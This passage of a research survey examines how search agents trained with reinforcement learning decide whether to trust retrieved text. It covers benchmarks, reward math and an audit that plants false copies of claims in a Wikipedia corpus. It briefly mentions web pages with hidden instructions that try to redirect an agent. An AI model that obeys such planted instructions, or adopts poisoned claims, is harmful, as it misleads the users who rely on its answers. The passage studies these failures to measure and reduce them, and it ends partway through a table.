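When all errors fall on B, a single passage from the better source is no longer enough to overturn A, which has a probability of 0.45. A passage from the poorer source should barely change the agent's belief. Two corpora with the same share of false passages can therefore warrant different levels of trust. Honest mistakes in an encyclopedia are probably spread over more wrong answers than deliberate falsehoods are, so an agent trained on an encyclopedia may trust text containing deliberate falsehoods too much, even if r stays the same.

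In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) describe a version of the model that replaces the assumption of evenly spread errors with the distribution of answers in the collected data. They had 2.8 billion facts extracted from the web, but an agent in the middle of a search would have to guess how errors cluster or learn it beforehand.

### The right default depends on the deployment

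Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, apply similar reasoning to a whole deployment. They write π for the probability that an answer in the retrieved text is right. If deployments differ only in π, any fixed rule, such as always following the text, has an expected score of

S(π) = πS(1) + (1 − π)S(0),

where S(1) is its score when the text is right and S(0) its score when the text is wrong. This is a straight line. A decision-maker who knows π can change policy as it changes, and the best achievable score is a curve that never falls below any of these lines.

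To test this, Pham Van and Tran built GRACE, a benchmark that keeps each question fixed and changes only the supporting facts. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining every question scores zero. With a Qwen3.5 model, the methods that follow the retrieved text, or leave the choice to the model, scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. A method that scored 70 with right facts and −65 with wrong ones would do worse than declining every question if fewer than about 48% of the texts were right.

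The size of a disagreement between the text and the model's memory doesn't show which one is wrong, so basing the rule on it doesn't solve the problem. The AdaCAD method gives the text more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. On questions that a Llama model could answer correctly by itself, the model gave a wrong answer for 70% of the wrong texts with AdaCAD and 20% without it.

Pham Van and Tran's system combines a stated value of π with calibrated estimates of what the model knows. With π set to the actual share of correct texts, it beat the best fixed method at every mixture they tried, by up to 26 points. This result depends on knowing π, which is hard to know on the open web. The method also needs a model that knows something about the subject. On housing law questions, which the model got wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 and a plain reader scored 11.4.

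### Abilities that are easily confused with trust

An answer is faithful if it accurately reports what its source contains. In May 2024 Google's search engine displayed an answer that said to put glue in pizza sauce. As Pham Van and Tran point out, the answer was faithful to the retrieved page, but that page was a joke in a forum thread, and the mistake was to treat it as true. An agent can also misread an accurate page, and this shouldn't count against the page. *Knowledge-Based Trust* reports that errors in extracting facts from web pages were far more common than errors on the pages themselves, so a system that confuses the two will distrust reliable websites.

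Many scores for answers based on retrieved text measure something close to faithfulness. *ConflictScore* (2026), for example, compares each claim with each document and treats all the documents as equally reliable. An answer that fairly reports a disagreement between a medical authority and a conspiracy website could do well on such a score even if it gives neither side the right weight.

Tolerance of irrelevant passages is the ability to find the useful text among the useless. It shows little about trust, because an irrelevant passage may be true. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) generates search results and varies their relevance, factual accuracy and apparent credibility separately. The paper calls apparent credibility "trustworthiness", by which it means a page's style, structure and address, and a page that looks credible can still be wrong.

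Web pages can also contain instructions aimed at the agent, such as a hidden order to recommend a product. An agent that obeys treats the page as a source of commands instead of evidence. This is a separate failure from believing the page's claims too readily, and an agent can have either problem without the other.

### Measuring trust

*ClashEval* (2024) was an early and influential attempt to measure how models weigh retrieved text against memory. Wu, Wu and Zou tested six models on 1,294 questions, on subjects from drug doses to Olympic records, first without a document and then with one whose answer they had altered to varying degrees. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for treating agitation, which the reference document gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 from memory and changed its answer to 30 when given the original document. It also accepted 45 from an altered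 version, but kept to 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300.

GPT-4o gave the document's false answer in 60.8% of cases where only its memory was right, and the document's true answer in 90.3% of cases where only the document was right. For Claude Opus, the figures were 31.3% and 90.1%. Opus accepted about half as many false answers and almost as many true ones, which lowering its default trust alone wouldn't have achieved. The experiment didn't vary the reliability of the sources, so Opus was distinguishing between claims rather than sources. Models were also less likely to follow a document when its answer was further from the truth, or when they had been more confident in the answer it contradicted. Both tendencies are correct on the Bayesian account.

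Wu and colleagues warn that false documents were much more common in their dataset, *ClashEval*, than in ordinary use. In the version that Pham Van and Tran used in 2026, 89% of the records had an altered document. With the Llama model, a method that ignored the documents and declined 62% of the questions outscored Pham Van and Tran's own system, but it scored 53.9 points lower than their system on the unaltered documents. The standard instruction in *ClashEval* told models to use the retrieved text to answer, so some of their apparent trust in the text may have been obedience to the user. A looser instruction, which invited the model to use its judgment, made it less likely to follow the document.

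Later experiments let agents run their own searches. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered search results to contain a false answer and measured the adoption rate, the share of cases in which a planted false claim, once retrieved, appears in the final answer. For plausible false answers, the rate averaged 68.0% across 14 models. They note that adoption alone doesn't establish overreliance, because tools exist to supply what a model doesn't know. The worked example illustrates this. An agent with no idea of the answer initially gives all eleven options the same probability, and Bayes' rule then puts B at exactly r. Even at r = 0.60, B is far more probable than any other option. A perfectly calibrated agent that had to answer from that one passage would therefore adopt every false claim of this kind, an adoption rate of 100%.

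The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model answers correctly without a tool, which Yang, Song and colleagues define as getting at least two of three attempts right. It is better evidence of over-trust than the overall adoption rate because the model had the right answer available. But two correct answers out of three don't imply much confidence. An agent that gives A a probability of 0.70, as in the example, should still switch to B if the source is more than 70% reliable and errors are evenly spread.

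An agent that ignores everything it retrieves will have an override rate of zero, so that rate should be reported alongside how often the agent accepts a true correction. When Wu and colleagues gave Claude Opus five documents instead of one, its acceptance of false answers fell from 28.7% to 23.7%, which on its own would look like an improvement. But its acceptance of true answers fell further, from 90.1% to 77.8%.

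Conditional deference is the share of an agent's correct answers on the clean corpus that change to the false answer once false passages are added. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) uses it for agents that search a corpus in which the true passage remains available. The measure covers searching, reading and answering together, which makes it realistic but hard to interpret. An agent that gives the false answer may have read the true passage and believed the false ones, or it may have stopped searching before it found the true one. Only a record of what the agent retrieved can distinguish these cases. Each agent is also scored only on the questions it answered correctly on the clean corpus, so a comparison between a weak agent and a strong one may cover different questions.

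Abstention is declining to answer because the evidence is missing or inadequate. Whether an agent should abstain depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ. An answer that is correct with probability p has an expected score of p − λ(1 − p), so answering beats abstaining only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the threshold is 0.50. In the worked example with r = 0.60, neither A (0.49) nor B (0.32) reaches it, so the agent should search again or decline.

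A high abstention rate can reflect good judgment or indiscriminate caution. To distinguish the two, Rousseau and colleagues give full credit for a correct answer, no credit for a wrong one, and 1 − ρ for an abstention, where ρ is the product of three shares of the documents, namely the share that look credible, the share that are relevant and the share that are factually correct. An abstention therefore gets no credit when every document meets all three criteria, and full credit when none is relevant.

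Testing whether a model discriminates between sources requires keeping the claims the same and changing only who makes them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, buildings and events, and measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources. Eleven of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, but repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. Most models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when it was offered, even though they had too little information to settle the conflict.

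The models included several from Qwen2.5, the family Search-R1 started from, so some sensitivity to source labels probably exists before any search training. That sensitivity may not track reliability. The facts were invented, so the experiment can't show whether following the labels would make a model's answers more accurate. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, and popularity is a doubtful guide to reliability. *Knowledge-Based Trust* gives the example of gossip websites. Most of them rank highly in measures of how many other pages link to them, but few people would call them reliable.

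### Hard cases

Suppose a website known for fabrications correctly reports that a bridge has closed. An agent that doesn't believe the report has missed a true claim, but its trust may still be well calibrated, because most similar claims from that site would be false. The agent should look for confirmation elsewhere. If it finds none, declining to answer is reasonable, and a test that marks only the final answer would penalise the agent unfairly. *DeepStress* gives full credit to an agent that answers correctly from a disreputable-looking page and partial credit to one that abstains.

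A false claim in a reputable source is the opposite problem. An agent with no knowledge of its own should usually accept claims from a source that is 95% reliable, and it will be wrong one time in twenty. Judging sources better wouldn't help, since the source is good. The agent's only protection is its own knowledge, including a sense of what a plausible answer looks like. One of the altered search results in Yang, Song and colleagues' experiment gave the name of the German chancellor as "11". Accepting that is a much clearer sign of over-trust than accepting a birth year that is off by one.

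Experiments that plant false answers in real pages often create this second case, because they change only the answer. If an agent often adopts the planted answers, that is evidence of high default trust, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have been more careful with a worse source.

A page that was right in 2018 may be wrong now because the facts have changed. Its reliability for a question about the present is roughly its original reliability multiplied by the chance that the fact hasn't changed. If a page was 95% reliable when it was written, and there is a 40% chance that the officeholder it names has since been replaced, its reliability for a question about who holds the office now is about 0.57. For a question about someone's birthplace, which doesn't change, it is still 0.95. Lee and See call this kind of adjustment temporal specificity, meaning that trust should reflect both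 the long-run record and changes in circumstances that affect performance.

Outdated pages also tend to share an error, since they all name the previous holder of the office, so their agreement is weak evidence, as in the lower half of the table above. The model's memory may contain the old name too, and will then seem to confirm the page. Some of the false answers that Yang, Song and colleagues planted were once correct, such as Olaf Scholz as German chancellor. An agent that adopts one of these may have judged the publisher correctly but overlooked the date.

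## Why rewards on a clean corpus favour accepting what is retrieved

Training could raise an agent's default trust, improve its source discrimination, do both or do neither. The way researchers reward search agents gives some reason to expect higher default trust and almost no reason to expect better discrimination. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li state a version of the argument: on a clean corpus, exact match rewards an agent for stopping at the first passage that states an answer, and gives a wrong guess the same score as a refusal. Spelled out in full, the argument runs:

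- On a clean corpus, a relevant passage that states an answer is usually right.
- Exact match rewards the agent for repeating that answer and gives nothing for doubting it.
- No training question rewards the agent for rejecting a relevant but false passage.
- An agent that trusts every passage therefore earns as much as one that trusts only good sources, so training doesn't favour the more careful agent.

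All four claims are roughly true of agents like Search-R1, but each needs qualifying.

### Relevant passages are usually right

The audit that found contradictions for 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts suggests that false passages are uncommon, although it counted conflicts, not errors. In training, a passage is useful if it agrees with the reference answer, whether or not it is true. The reference answers also come from Wikipedia, so when a passage is wrong, the reference will often contain the same error. If Wikipedia gave the wrong birthplace for a singer and an annotator copied it, the agent would earn 1 for repeating the mistake and 0 for correcting it. Passages in wiki-18 therefore probably agree with the reference answers more often than they are true.

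In the earlier example with eleven possible answers, a passage giving B outweighed the agent's 70% confidence in A, its answer from memory, only if the source was more than 70% reliable. The same rule holds for any initial confidence a in A, if the remaining probability is divided equally among the other ten answers. After the agent reads a passage from a source with reliability r, B's probability is proportional to (1 − a)r/10 and A's to a(1 − r)/10, so B is more likely than A exactly when r > a. If the source is 95% reliable, the agent should keep its own answer only if it was more than 95% confident to begin with.

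Small models are rarely accurate enough to justify that much confidence. Jin, Zeng and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, answering without retrieval, matched the reference answer on 13.4% of Natural Questions and 18.3% of HotpotQA. Accepting what Wikipedia says is the right policy for such a model during training. The only worry is that the model will keep accepting retrieved text in settings where it shouldn't.

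A true passage can also mislead if it only looks relevant. A search for a singer's birthplace may return the biography of someone else with the same name. An agent gets more reward if it notices this, so training on Wikipedia does encourage one kind of caution. But the agent learns to check whether a passage is about the right person, not whether it is true.

### What exact match rewards

According to *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025), exact match normalises the agent's answer and the accepted answers, for example by lowercasing them and removing punctuation, then gives credit if the agent's answer matches any accepted one. For the question about the singer behind the perfume, "mccomb mississippi" would earn 1, but "Probably McComb, Mississippi" would earn 0, the same as "Houston" or "I don't know". An agent gains nothing from writing doubts in its thoughts unless they change its answer.

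An agent that doubts the first passage may search again and find a better one, and it earns a reward whenever this turns a wrong answer into a right one. But if the first relevant passage is usually right, the extra search rarely improves the answer and gives the agent another chance to go wrong.

A correct answer earns the full reward even when the evidence for it is thin. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) includes transcripts for a question about which celebrated American animator's style the French film *Delicatessen* follows. One agent found a passage saying that the film's North American release was "presented by Terry Gilliam". It searched again, got a passage about the animator Joseph Barbera, and answered "Terry Gilliam", which matches the reference answer. None of the printed passages describes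 Gilliam's style. A second agent, trained with a weaker search tool, searched three times without finding the answer and wrote "Fail to answer". Exact match gives that honest reply a score of 0, the same as it would give a guess of Barbera.

Common variants of the reward have the same gap. Jin, Yoon and colleagues added a reward for correct formatting, under which a 7-billion-parameter model earned 1 for a right answer in the correct format and 0.4 for a wrong one. "I don't know" in that format would also earn 0.4. In another variant, a wrong answer earned a further 0.1 if the retrieved passages contained the reference answer. This rewards finding the right text but not judging it. Average exact match fell slightly with this variant, from 0.434 to 0.419. Word overlap, which R1-Searcher and several later agents use, allows more variation in phrasing, but "I don't know" shares no words with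 most reference answers, so it usually earns nothing there either.

### One update, worked through

Suppose an agent attempts a question eight times and retrieves the same true passage each time. In five attempts it gives the passage's answer, in two it gives a different answer from memory, and in one it declines to answer. Under exact match, those five attempts get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0.

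The group's mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625, and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484. GRPO's formula then gives each attempt the following credit, usually called its advantage.

| What the attempt does | Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats the passage's answer | 5 | 1 | +0.77 |
| Answers from memory instead | 2 | 0 | −1.29 |
| Declines to answer | 1 | 0 | −1.29 |

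*OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on how the program computes the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight in that calculation would give +0.72 and −1.21. Either way, the update makes accepting the passage more likely and both alternatives less likely. It discourages the attempt that declined to answer as much as the two that persisted with a wrong answer.

The five successful attempts also get identical credit, even if the model looked for a second passage to confirm the first in one attempt and copied the first name it saw in another. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO's objective therefore does not depend on how the model divides its probability among correct responses.

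Suppose all eight attempts accept the passage. Every advantage is then 0, which *F-GRPO* (2026) calls "zero learning signal". This would happen often with a model that was already trusting. If each attempt accepts a true passage with probability 0.9, all eight will accept it 43% of the time, and with probability 0.99, 92% of the time. Training therefore does less to increase acceptance as acceptance becomes universal. If the base model already believed nearly everything it retrieved, training may have preserved that trust without raising it.

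In real groups, attempts can also fail for reasons unrelated to trust. Suppose the model finds the passage and accepts it in six attempts, but writes poor queries and answers wrongly in two. Each of the six successful attempts gets an advantage of +0.58, which applies to every word the model wrote in it, including words that repeated the passage. This reinforces acceptance somewhat, even though the model didn't reject anything in any attempt. It can hardly raise the chance of accepting a similar passage if that chance was already close to 1, but it might affect how the model treats text it was less inclined to believe.

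Neither group size nor the choice of algorithm changes this reasoning. Jin, Zeng and colleagues used groups of five in their GRPO runs, but trained their best-known agent with PPO. With their settings, the credit for a word is essentially the final reward minus what PPO's second network predicts at that point. If the network predicts 0.625 once the passage has arrived, repeating the passage's answer gets a credit of +0.375, while overriding it or declining to answer gets −0.625. Once the network has learned to predict 1, repeating the answer gets zero credit.

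### When declining to answer pays

An agent that can't tell whether to believe a passage could decline to answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right exceeds the threshold given earlier, λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for being wrong.

Exact match has no penalty for wrong answers, so λ and the threshold are both 0. Any guess with some chance of matching the reference beats abstaining. An agent whose best answer has a probability of 0.49 should decline or search again if the penalty is 1, but under exact match it should answer.

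*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves the same point for any grading that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. Abstaining is never the best option under such grading, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for mistakes, which is the same rule rearranged to give the penalty. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3 points, and a threshold of 90% gives 9 points.

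Adding a penalty for wrong answers to GRPO doesn't work as the formula suggests. Yang, Zeng and Li show that dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the size of the penalty. If two attempts in a group abstain and the other six are wrong, the abstentions get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong answers get −0.58, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10. The size still matters when some attempts are correct. In the worked group above, a penalty of 1 would change the advantages to −1.60 for overriding and −0.44 for declining. But on hard questions where no attempt is correct, the update favours abstaining by the same amount whatever the penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, an agent should answer whenever it has more than a 9% chance of being right. Yang, Zeng and Li found that standard GRPO with this penalty instead produced agents that declined 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps.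 They kept the intended threshold by leaving out the division.

Rewarding abstention directly can also go wrong. In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding only correctness discourages search agents from admitting uncertainty, and they found that abstention fell after such training. They then gave "I don't know" a reward of 0.5 whenever no attempt in the group was correct. The model learned to give up on difficult questions, and its accuracy improved less than with the correctness-only reward.

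This is probably because abstaining becomes more attractive as it spreads. If the other seven attempts all try to answer, and each attempt has the same chance of success, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when that chance is below about 15%. If the other seven abstain, no correct answer can cancel the reward for abstaining, so abstaining is better whenever the chance of success is below 50%. To counter this, Liu and colleagues withheld the reward early in training, unless abstention became very rare, and later withheld it on questions where the attempts were still producing many different answers.

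A well-designed reward for abstaining might not teach an agent to distrust a passage. On a clean corpus, the agent could learn exactly when its searches have failed and still treat every relevant passage as 95% reliable.

### Rejecting a false passage is rarely rewarded

Some training questions do reward rejection, because Wikipedia contains errors. Suppose that 3 of every 100 relevant passages disagree with the reference answer, and that the agent rejects 5% of relevant passages, whether true or false. Suppose also that its memory is right whenever the passage is wrong, an assumption that favours rejection. If only one attempt in a group of eight rejects a false passage, that attempt gets a large advantage of +2.65. But an attempt that is alone in rejecting a true passage gets −2.65, and this happens about 32 times as often. On balance, training discourages rejection unless the agent can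 see something that distinguishes false passages from true ones.

A search agent can look for signs of error in the claims it retrieves, such as a birth year of 1098 for a pop singer or a date that a neighbouring passage contradicts. If such signs predict errors in wiki-18, training can reward the agent for heeding them. It can't reward the agent for paying attention to the publisher, because every passage has the same one. Training on Wikipedia might therefore make an agent somewhat better at judging claims without making it any better at judging sources.

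The agent also has to reject a false passage at least occasionally before training can reward it for doing so. If all eight attempts in a group repeat the false answer, they all receive a reward of 0 and the agent learns nothing from them. Jin, Yoon and colleagues saw a similar problem with searching. A model that DeepSeek had specialised for reasoning seldom managed to call the search tool early in training, so it had few successes to learn from. Its average exact match was 0.100 after GRPO, compared with 0.420 for the general-purpose Qwen model of the same size. The DeepSeek model did better with PPO, reaching 0.344.

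*ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that training never includes bad text. It replaces the search engine during training with a language model that writes documents on request. One word in the model's instructions determines whether the documents are "useful" or "noisy", and the chance of noisy ones rises over time. With the default setting, only a third of that rise happens in the first half of training, so most of the noisy documents come later, after the agent has learned the basics.

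To teach the simulator the difference between useful and noisy documents, Sun and colleagues collected real search results and had a language model label as noisy any that lacked enough information to answer the query. This label doesn't reliably identify false documents. A page on the wrong subject would be labelled noisy, but a page that confidently stated a wrong answer might well pass as useful. Some of the simulated documents probably contain false answers, since the simulator receives the right answer along with a request for noisy information. ZeroSearch's agents may therefore have had some practice at rejecting relevant falsehoods. But all the documents come from the same simulator, and nothing in the method links falsehood to a recognisable kind of source.

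### Equal rewards for careful and careless agents

Suppose one agent believes every relevant passage, while a second believes passages that read like an encyclopedia but looks for confirmation when a passage reads like a sales page. Wiki-18 has no sales pages, so the two agents do the same thing on every training question, earn the same rewards and receive the same updates. They would differ only after deployment, where the second agent would do better on a mixture of good and poor sources, as in the earlier example.

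An agent that sought confirmation of everything, even encyclopedia articles, would probably do slightly worse in training than one that accepted everything or one whose caution depended on the source. It would use up its limited actions and have more opportunities to be distracted. Training therefore mildly discourages indiscriminate caution, but neither rewards nor discourages caution that depends on the source.

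Equal rewards won't necessarily make a trained agent careless, because training starts from a model that already has habits. These probably include some of the sensitivity to source labels that Schuster and colleagues measured. Jin, Zeng and colleagues' training objective also includes a small penalty (coefficient 0.001) for moving away from the starting model. When different behaviours earn the same reward, this penalty favours what the model did before. But it applies only to training transcripts, so it does little to protect the model's reactions to text that never appears in them.

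The incentive argument therefore gives no reason to expect training to improve an agent's ability to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, but it doesn't show that training makes agents gullible. For that ability to get worse, what the model learns about Wikipedia passages would have to carry over to other text. This is plausible because the same weights handle both, and an update that makes the model more likely to repeat an encyclopedia entry may also make it more likely to repeat anything between the same tags. But we can't tell from the reward alone how much would carry over.

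### What agents learn when search is useless

If agents rely on search because it helps them earn rewards, they should stop relying on it when it doesn't. Jin, Yoon and colleagues tested this by training the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with four search tools. Each tool drew three passages per query from wiki-18, and every training run used the same questions and the PPO algorithm. One tool ignored the query and returned random passages. Another, BM25, ranked passages by the words they shared with the query. The other two used the dense retriever E5, one with an approximate search for the nearest passages and the other with a slower, exact search.

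The table gives the results after training, when each agent used the tool it had trained with. Recall is the share of the needed material that the tool returned.

| Search tool | Average recall | Average exact match | Searching during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random passages | 0.000 | 0.241 | Quickly stops |
| BM25 | 0.176 | 0.352 | Gradually increases |
| E5, approximate | 0.261 | 0.379 | Moderate |
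| E5, exact | 0.304 | 0.430 | Moderate |

The agent given random passages soon learned to answer from memory. Its average score of 0.241 is close to the 0.276 that the same base model reached in the Search-R1 experiments after reinforcement learning without a search tool. It did acceptably on TriviaQA (0.494), where the model can answer many questions from memory, and badly on MuSiQue (0.058).

One question in the transcripts is which member of the Hells Angels stabbed and beat a man at a rock concert in 1969. The agent trained on random passages didn't search, placed the event at Woodstock, and answered "Manson". The BM25 agent correctly identified the concert as Altamont, but twice retrieved a passage about fossil insects named after the Rolling Stones, and invented a name. The E5 agent searched once, found an article on the victim's death, and gave the right name, Alan Passaro.

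This is good evidence that how much an agent relies on search depends on its training environment, since the instruction and the reward were the same in all four cases and only the tool differed. The result also fits Jin, Zeng and colleagues' suggestion that returning five passages instead of three may discourage an agent from using retrieved text. With five passages, the training reward rose fastest at first, then declined and became unstable.

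BM25 returned less of the needed material than E5, and the agent responded by searching more often, presumably because another query still had some chance of success. The number of searches is therefore a poor measure of trust, since an agent may search often because it doubts what it has found or because it has found nothing.

The random passages were also irrelevant rather than false. The agent could see that an article about a railway station didn't answer a question about a rock concert, so it learned that calling the tool wasted an action. It had no chance to learn that a passage that does answer the question might be false. It is reasonable to predict, by analogy, that agents trained on relevant but unreliable passages would learn to rely on them less, but this experiment didn't test that.

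### Irrelevant passages and missing evidence

Ordinary training on wiki-18 also includes many failed searches. The three passages returned per query often include unhelpful ones, and many training questions depend on articles missing from the corpus. One might expect these failures to already teach agents some caution about retrieved text.

What an agent learns from missing evidence depends on which attempts earn a reward. Zhao and colleagues examined the 3,321 questions in their training set whose supporting documents were missing from wiki-18. With the Search-R1 method, every attempt was wrong on 1,624 of them and right on another 831, and the agent learned nothing from either group. On the remaining 866 questions, about a tenth of the training set, some attempts succeeded and others failed. Zhao and colleagues think that many of the successes were correct guesses from memory. On those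 questions, the update rewards guessing after a failed search and penalises any attempt that admits the evidence is missing.

These questions made training less effective. Agents trained on wiki-18 scored 2 to 6 points lower than agents trained on the corrected corpus when tested under the same conditions. After Zhao and colleagues removed the questions from the training set, the difference shrank to about a point or less. So missing evidence does affect what agents learn, but it affects what they learn about when to fall back on memory.

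Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, deliberately trained a Qwen2.5 model on questions with missing evidence. They used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs already supplied. A third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with only one, and a third with neither. One version of the model trained with an exact-match reward. Another also had to state its confidence, and lost the square of the difference between that confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). A wrong answer would lose 0.81 points at 90% confidence, but only 0.01 at 10%.

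The two versions were about equally accurate, at 63.0% and 62.1%, but the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.37 with the exact-match reward and 0.03 with the confidence reward. The exact-match model's confidence was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, even though two thirds of its training questions had lacked some of the evidence. Training on many such questions was evidently not enough to teach the model to recognise them.

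The comparison is a little unfair to exact match, because the version trained with that reward had no practice at stating its confidence before the test. Exact match also did not create the overconfidence on these questions, since the gap between confidence and accuracy was already 0.53 before any training and shrank as accuracy rose. On six other sets of questions, though, the gap widened from 0.40 to 0.46.

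Damani and colleagues' model didn't search for its own text, but their result bears on search agents because those agents are trained with a very similar reward and source of questions. It suggests that an agent can constantly face missing evidence and still not learn to lower its confidence in its answers, unless the reward depends on that confidence. Their confidence reward would correct this failure, but it would not by itself teach a model that relevant text can be false, because they removed relevant paragraphs and added no false ones.

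## Deference to repeated false claims before and after training

If training on Wikipedia makes agents more accepting of retrieved text, a trained agent should give answers from false passages more often than the model it started from. The most direct test is the audit in *EchoSpec*, where Yang, Zeng and Li added false claims to wiki-18 and compared published search agents with a model that had no search training. When the corpus contained many copies of a false claim, most of the trained agents gave the false answer more often than the untrained model. But even the untrained model gave it on more than half of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

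### How the audit works

Yang, Zeng and Li took 1,114 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, each with a known Wikipedia passage that states the answer. One question asks what year the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. The answer, 1887, appears in the article on William Randolph Hearst.

For each question, a language model wrote a short claim that stated the answer without any support, and then paraphrased it. Replacing the answer with a plausible wrong one, such as 1890, made these texts false. Yang, Zeng and Li added one, three or eight false copies to the corpus and left the true passage in place, so an agent could still retrieve it. True and false copies had the same wording apart from the answer, so style gave few clues about which were false. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored only 0.60 to 0.68 at telling them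 apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The rest of the setup, including the limit of four searches, follows Search-R1. The main measure is conditional deference, which is how often the copies change an agent's correct answer to the false one.

| Agent | One copy | Three copies | Eight copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B without search training | 41.9% | 57.2% | 58.8% |
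| Qwen2.5-7B after exact-match training | 35.2% | 59.5% | 67.7% |
| ZeroSearch | 53.0% | 69.6% | 72.9% |
| AutoRefine, from the instruction-tuned model | 47.8% | 63.0% | 72.2% |
| Search-R1 | 46.0% | 63.3% | 69.1% |
| ReSearch | 43.5% | 64.5% | 68.9% |
| R1-Searcher | 33.3% | 54.2% | 61.9% |
| AutoRefine, from the base model | 40.5% | 57.2% | 59.8% |
| AWA-RL | 48.4% | 55.6% | 58.6% |

Yang, Zeng and Li trained the agent in the second row themselves, using the Search-R1 recipe on multi-hop questions. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained the last agent, AWA-RL, by rewarding it for declining questions it was unlikely to get right.

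At eight copies, every trained agent except AWA-RL deferred more often than the untrained model, though AutoRefine's base version did so by only one point. Results were mixed at one copy, where R1-Searcher, AutoRefine's base version and the agent that Yang, Zeng and Li trained all deferred less often than the untrained model. If training simply raised default trust, deference should have gone up at one copy too.

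### How far the comparison can be trusted

The untrained model in the table is the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, but R1-Searcher and one of the AutoRefine agents started from the base version. This matters a lot, since the two AutoRefine agents differ by 12 points at eight copies, more than the 10 points between Search-R1 and the untrained model. Search-R1 probably started from the instruction-tuned version, because the Search-R1 model that Yang, Zeng and Li tested averaged 38.7% exact match on standard benchmarks, close to the 38.5% that Jin, Zeng and colleagues reported for their instruction-tuned variant.

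The instructions also differed, since the untrained model's allowed it to abstain, while the published agents kept their original instructions, most of which don't mention that option. Yang, Zeng and Li therefore reran Search-R1 with the untrained model's instruction and a retriever that withheld passages the agent had already seen. Search-R1 then deferred on 42.8% of questions at one copy and 66.0% at eight, compared with 41.0% and 60.1% for the untrained model with the same retriever. The gap at eight copies fell from 10 percentage points to 6. The change of instruction doesn't seem to have narrowed it, since changing the retriever alone had already lowered Search-R1's rate to 64.4%.

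AWA-RL is the hardest agent to interpret. Zhang and colleagues trained it with up to 20 turns per question, but the audit allowed only four searches. When the answer was missing from the corpus, about 60% of its attempts ended with a request for a fifth search.

Each agent is also scored on a different set of questions. Judging by the clean-corpus scores, the untrained model answered about 198 of the 1,114 questions correctly, and Search-R1 about 295. The additional questions that Search-R1 gets right may require more searching, and so may be easier to disrupt. With samples this small, the margin of error on the difference between the two agents is roughly 9 points either way. Search-R1's increase at eight copies is barely outside that margin, and its 4-point increase at one copy is well inside it.

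The first two rows of the table give the best comparison because they share a starting model and an instruction that allowed abstention. At eight copies of the false claim, deference rose with training from 58.8% to 67.7%, and across two training runs it ended between 63% and 69%. Yang, Zeng and Li found the same pattern with other retrievers. With BGE, training lowered deference from 40.8% to 37.6% at one copy and raised it from 61.7% to 67.7% at eight. With BM25, training lowered it from 46.4% to 40.7% at one copy and raised it from 60.6% to 68.0% at eight.

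The pattern doesn't hold for every starting model. Exact-match training raised deference at eight copies from 62.5% to 71.5% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but lowered it from 70.0% to 66.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. At one copy, the changes were in the same directions but slight. Yang, Zeng and Li conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies deference. That is probably right for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at many copies, but the increase is modest compared with the deference it showed before training. The untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model deferred about as often as the 7-billion one.

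### Why more copies produce more deference

Yang, Zeng and Li's explanation is that the false copies keep the agent from seeing the true passage. On the Flannery question, Search-R1 searched for "William Flannery architect for". All three results were false copies, which said Flannery worked for Hearst and that Hearst entered publishing in 1890. The agent answered "1890" without looking up Hearst.

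The copies rank so high partly because the experiment's design puts Flannery, Hearst and the year together in each one, whereas Wikipedia spreads the same information over two articles. Each copy therefore matches the question better than any genuine passage could. A false claim on the web would rarely fit a multi-hop question this well unless someone had written it for that purpose.

Search-R1 also searched less when the corpus contained copies of a claim. It averaged 2.49 searches per question on the clean corpus and about 1.9 with eight copies, whether the copies were true or false. Across the agents in this part of the audit, eight true copies raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, and eight false ones lowered it to 5–9%. Accepting an unsupported claim and stopping therefore works well when the claims are true.

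To test the explanation, Yang, Zeng and Li checked whether each agent had retrieved the true passage that settles the question. The table's first row gives evidence reach, the share of runs in which the agent retrieved that passage. The table covers only questions that the agent answered correctly on the clean corpus.

| | Untrained, one copy | Untrained, eight copies | Exact-match training, one copy | Exact-match training, eight copies |
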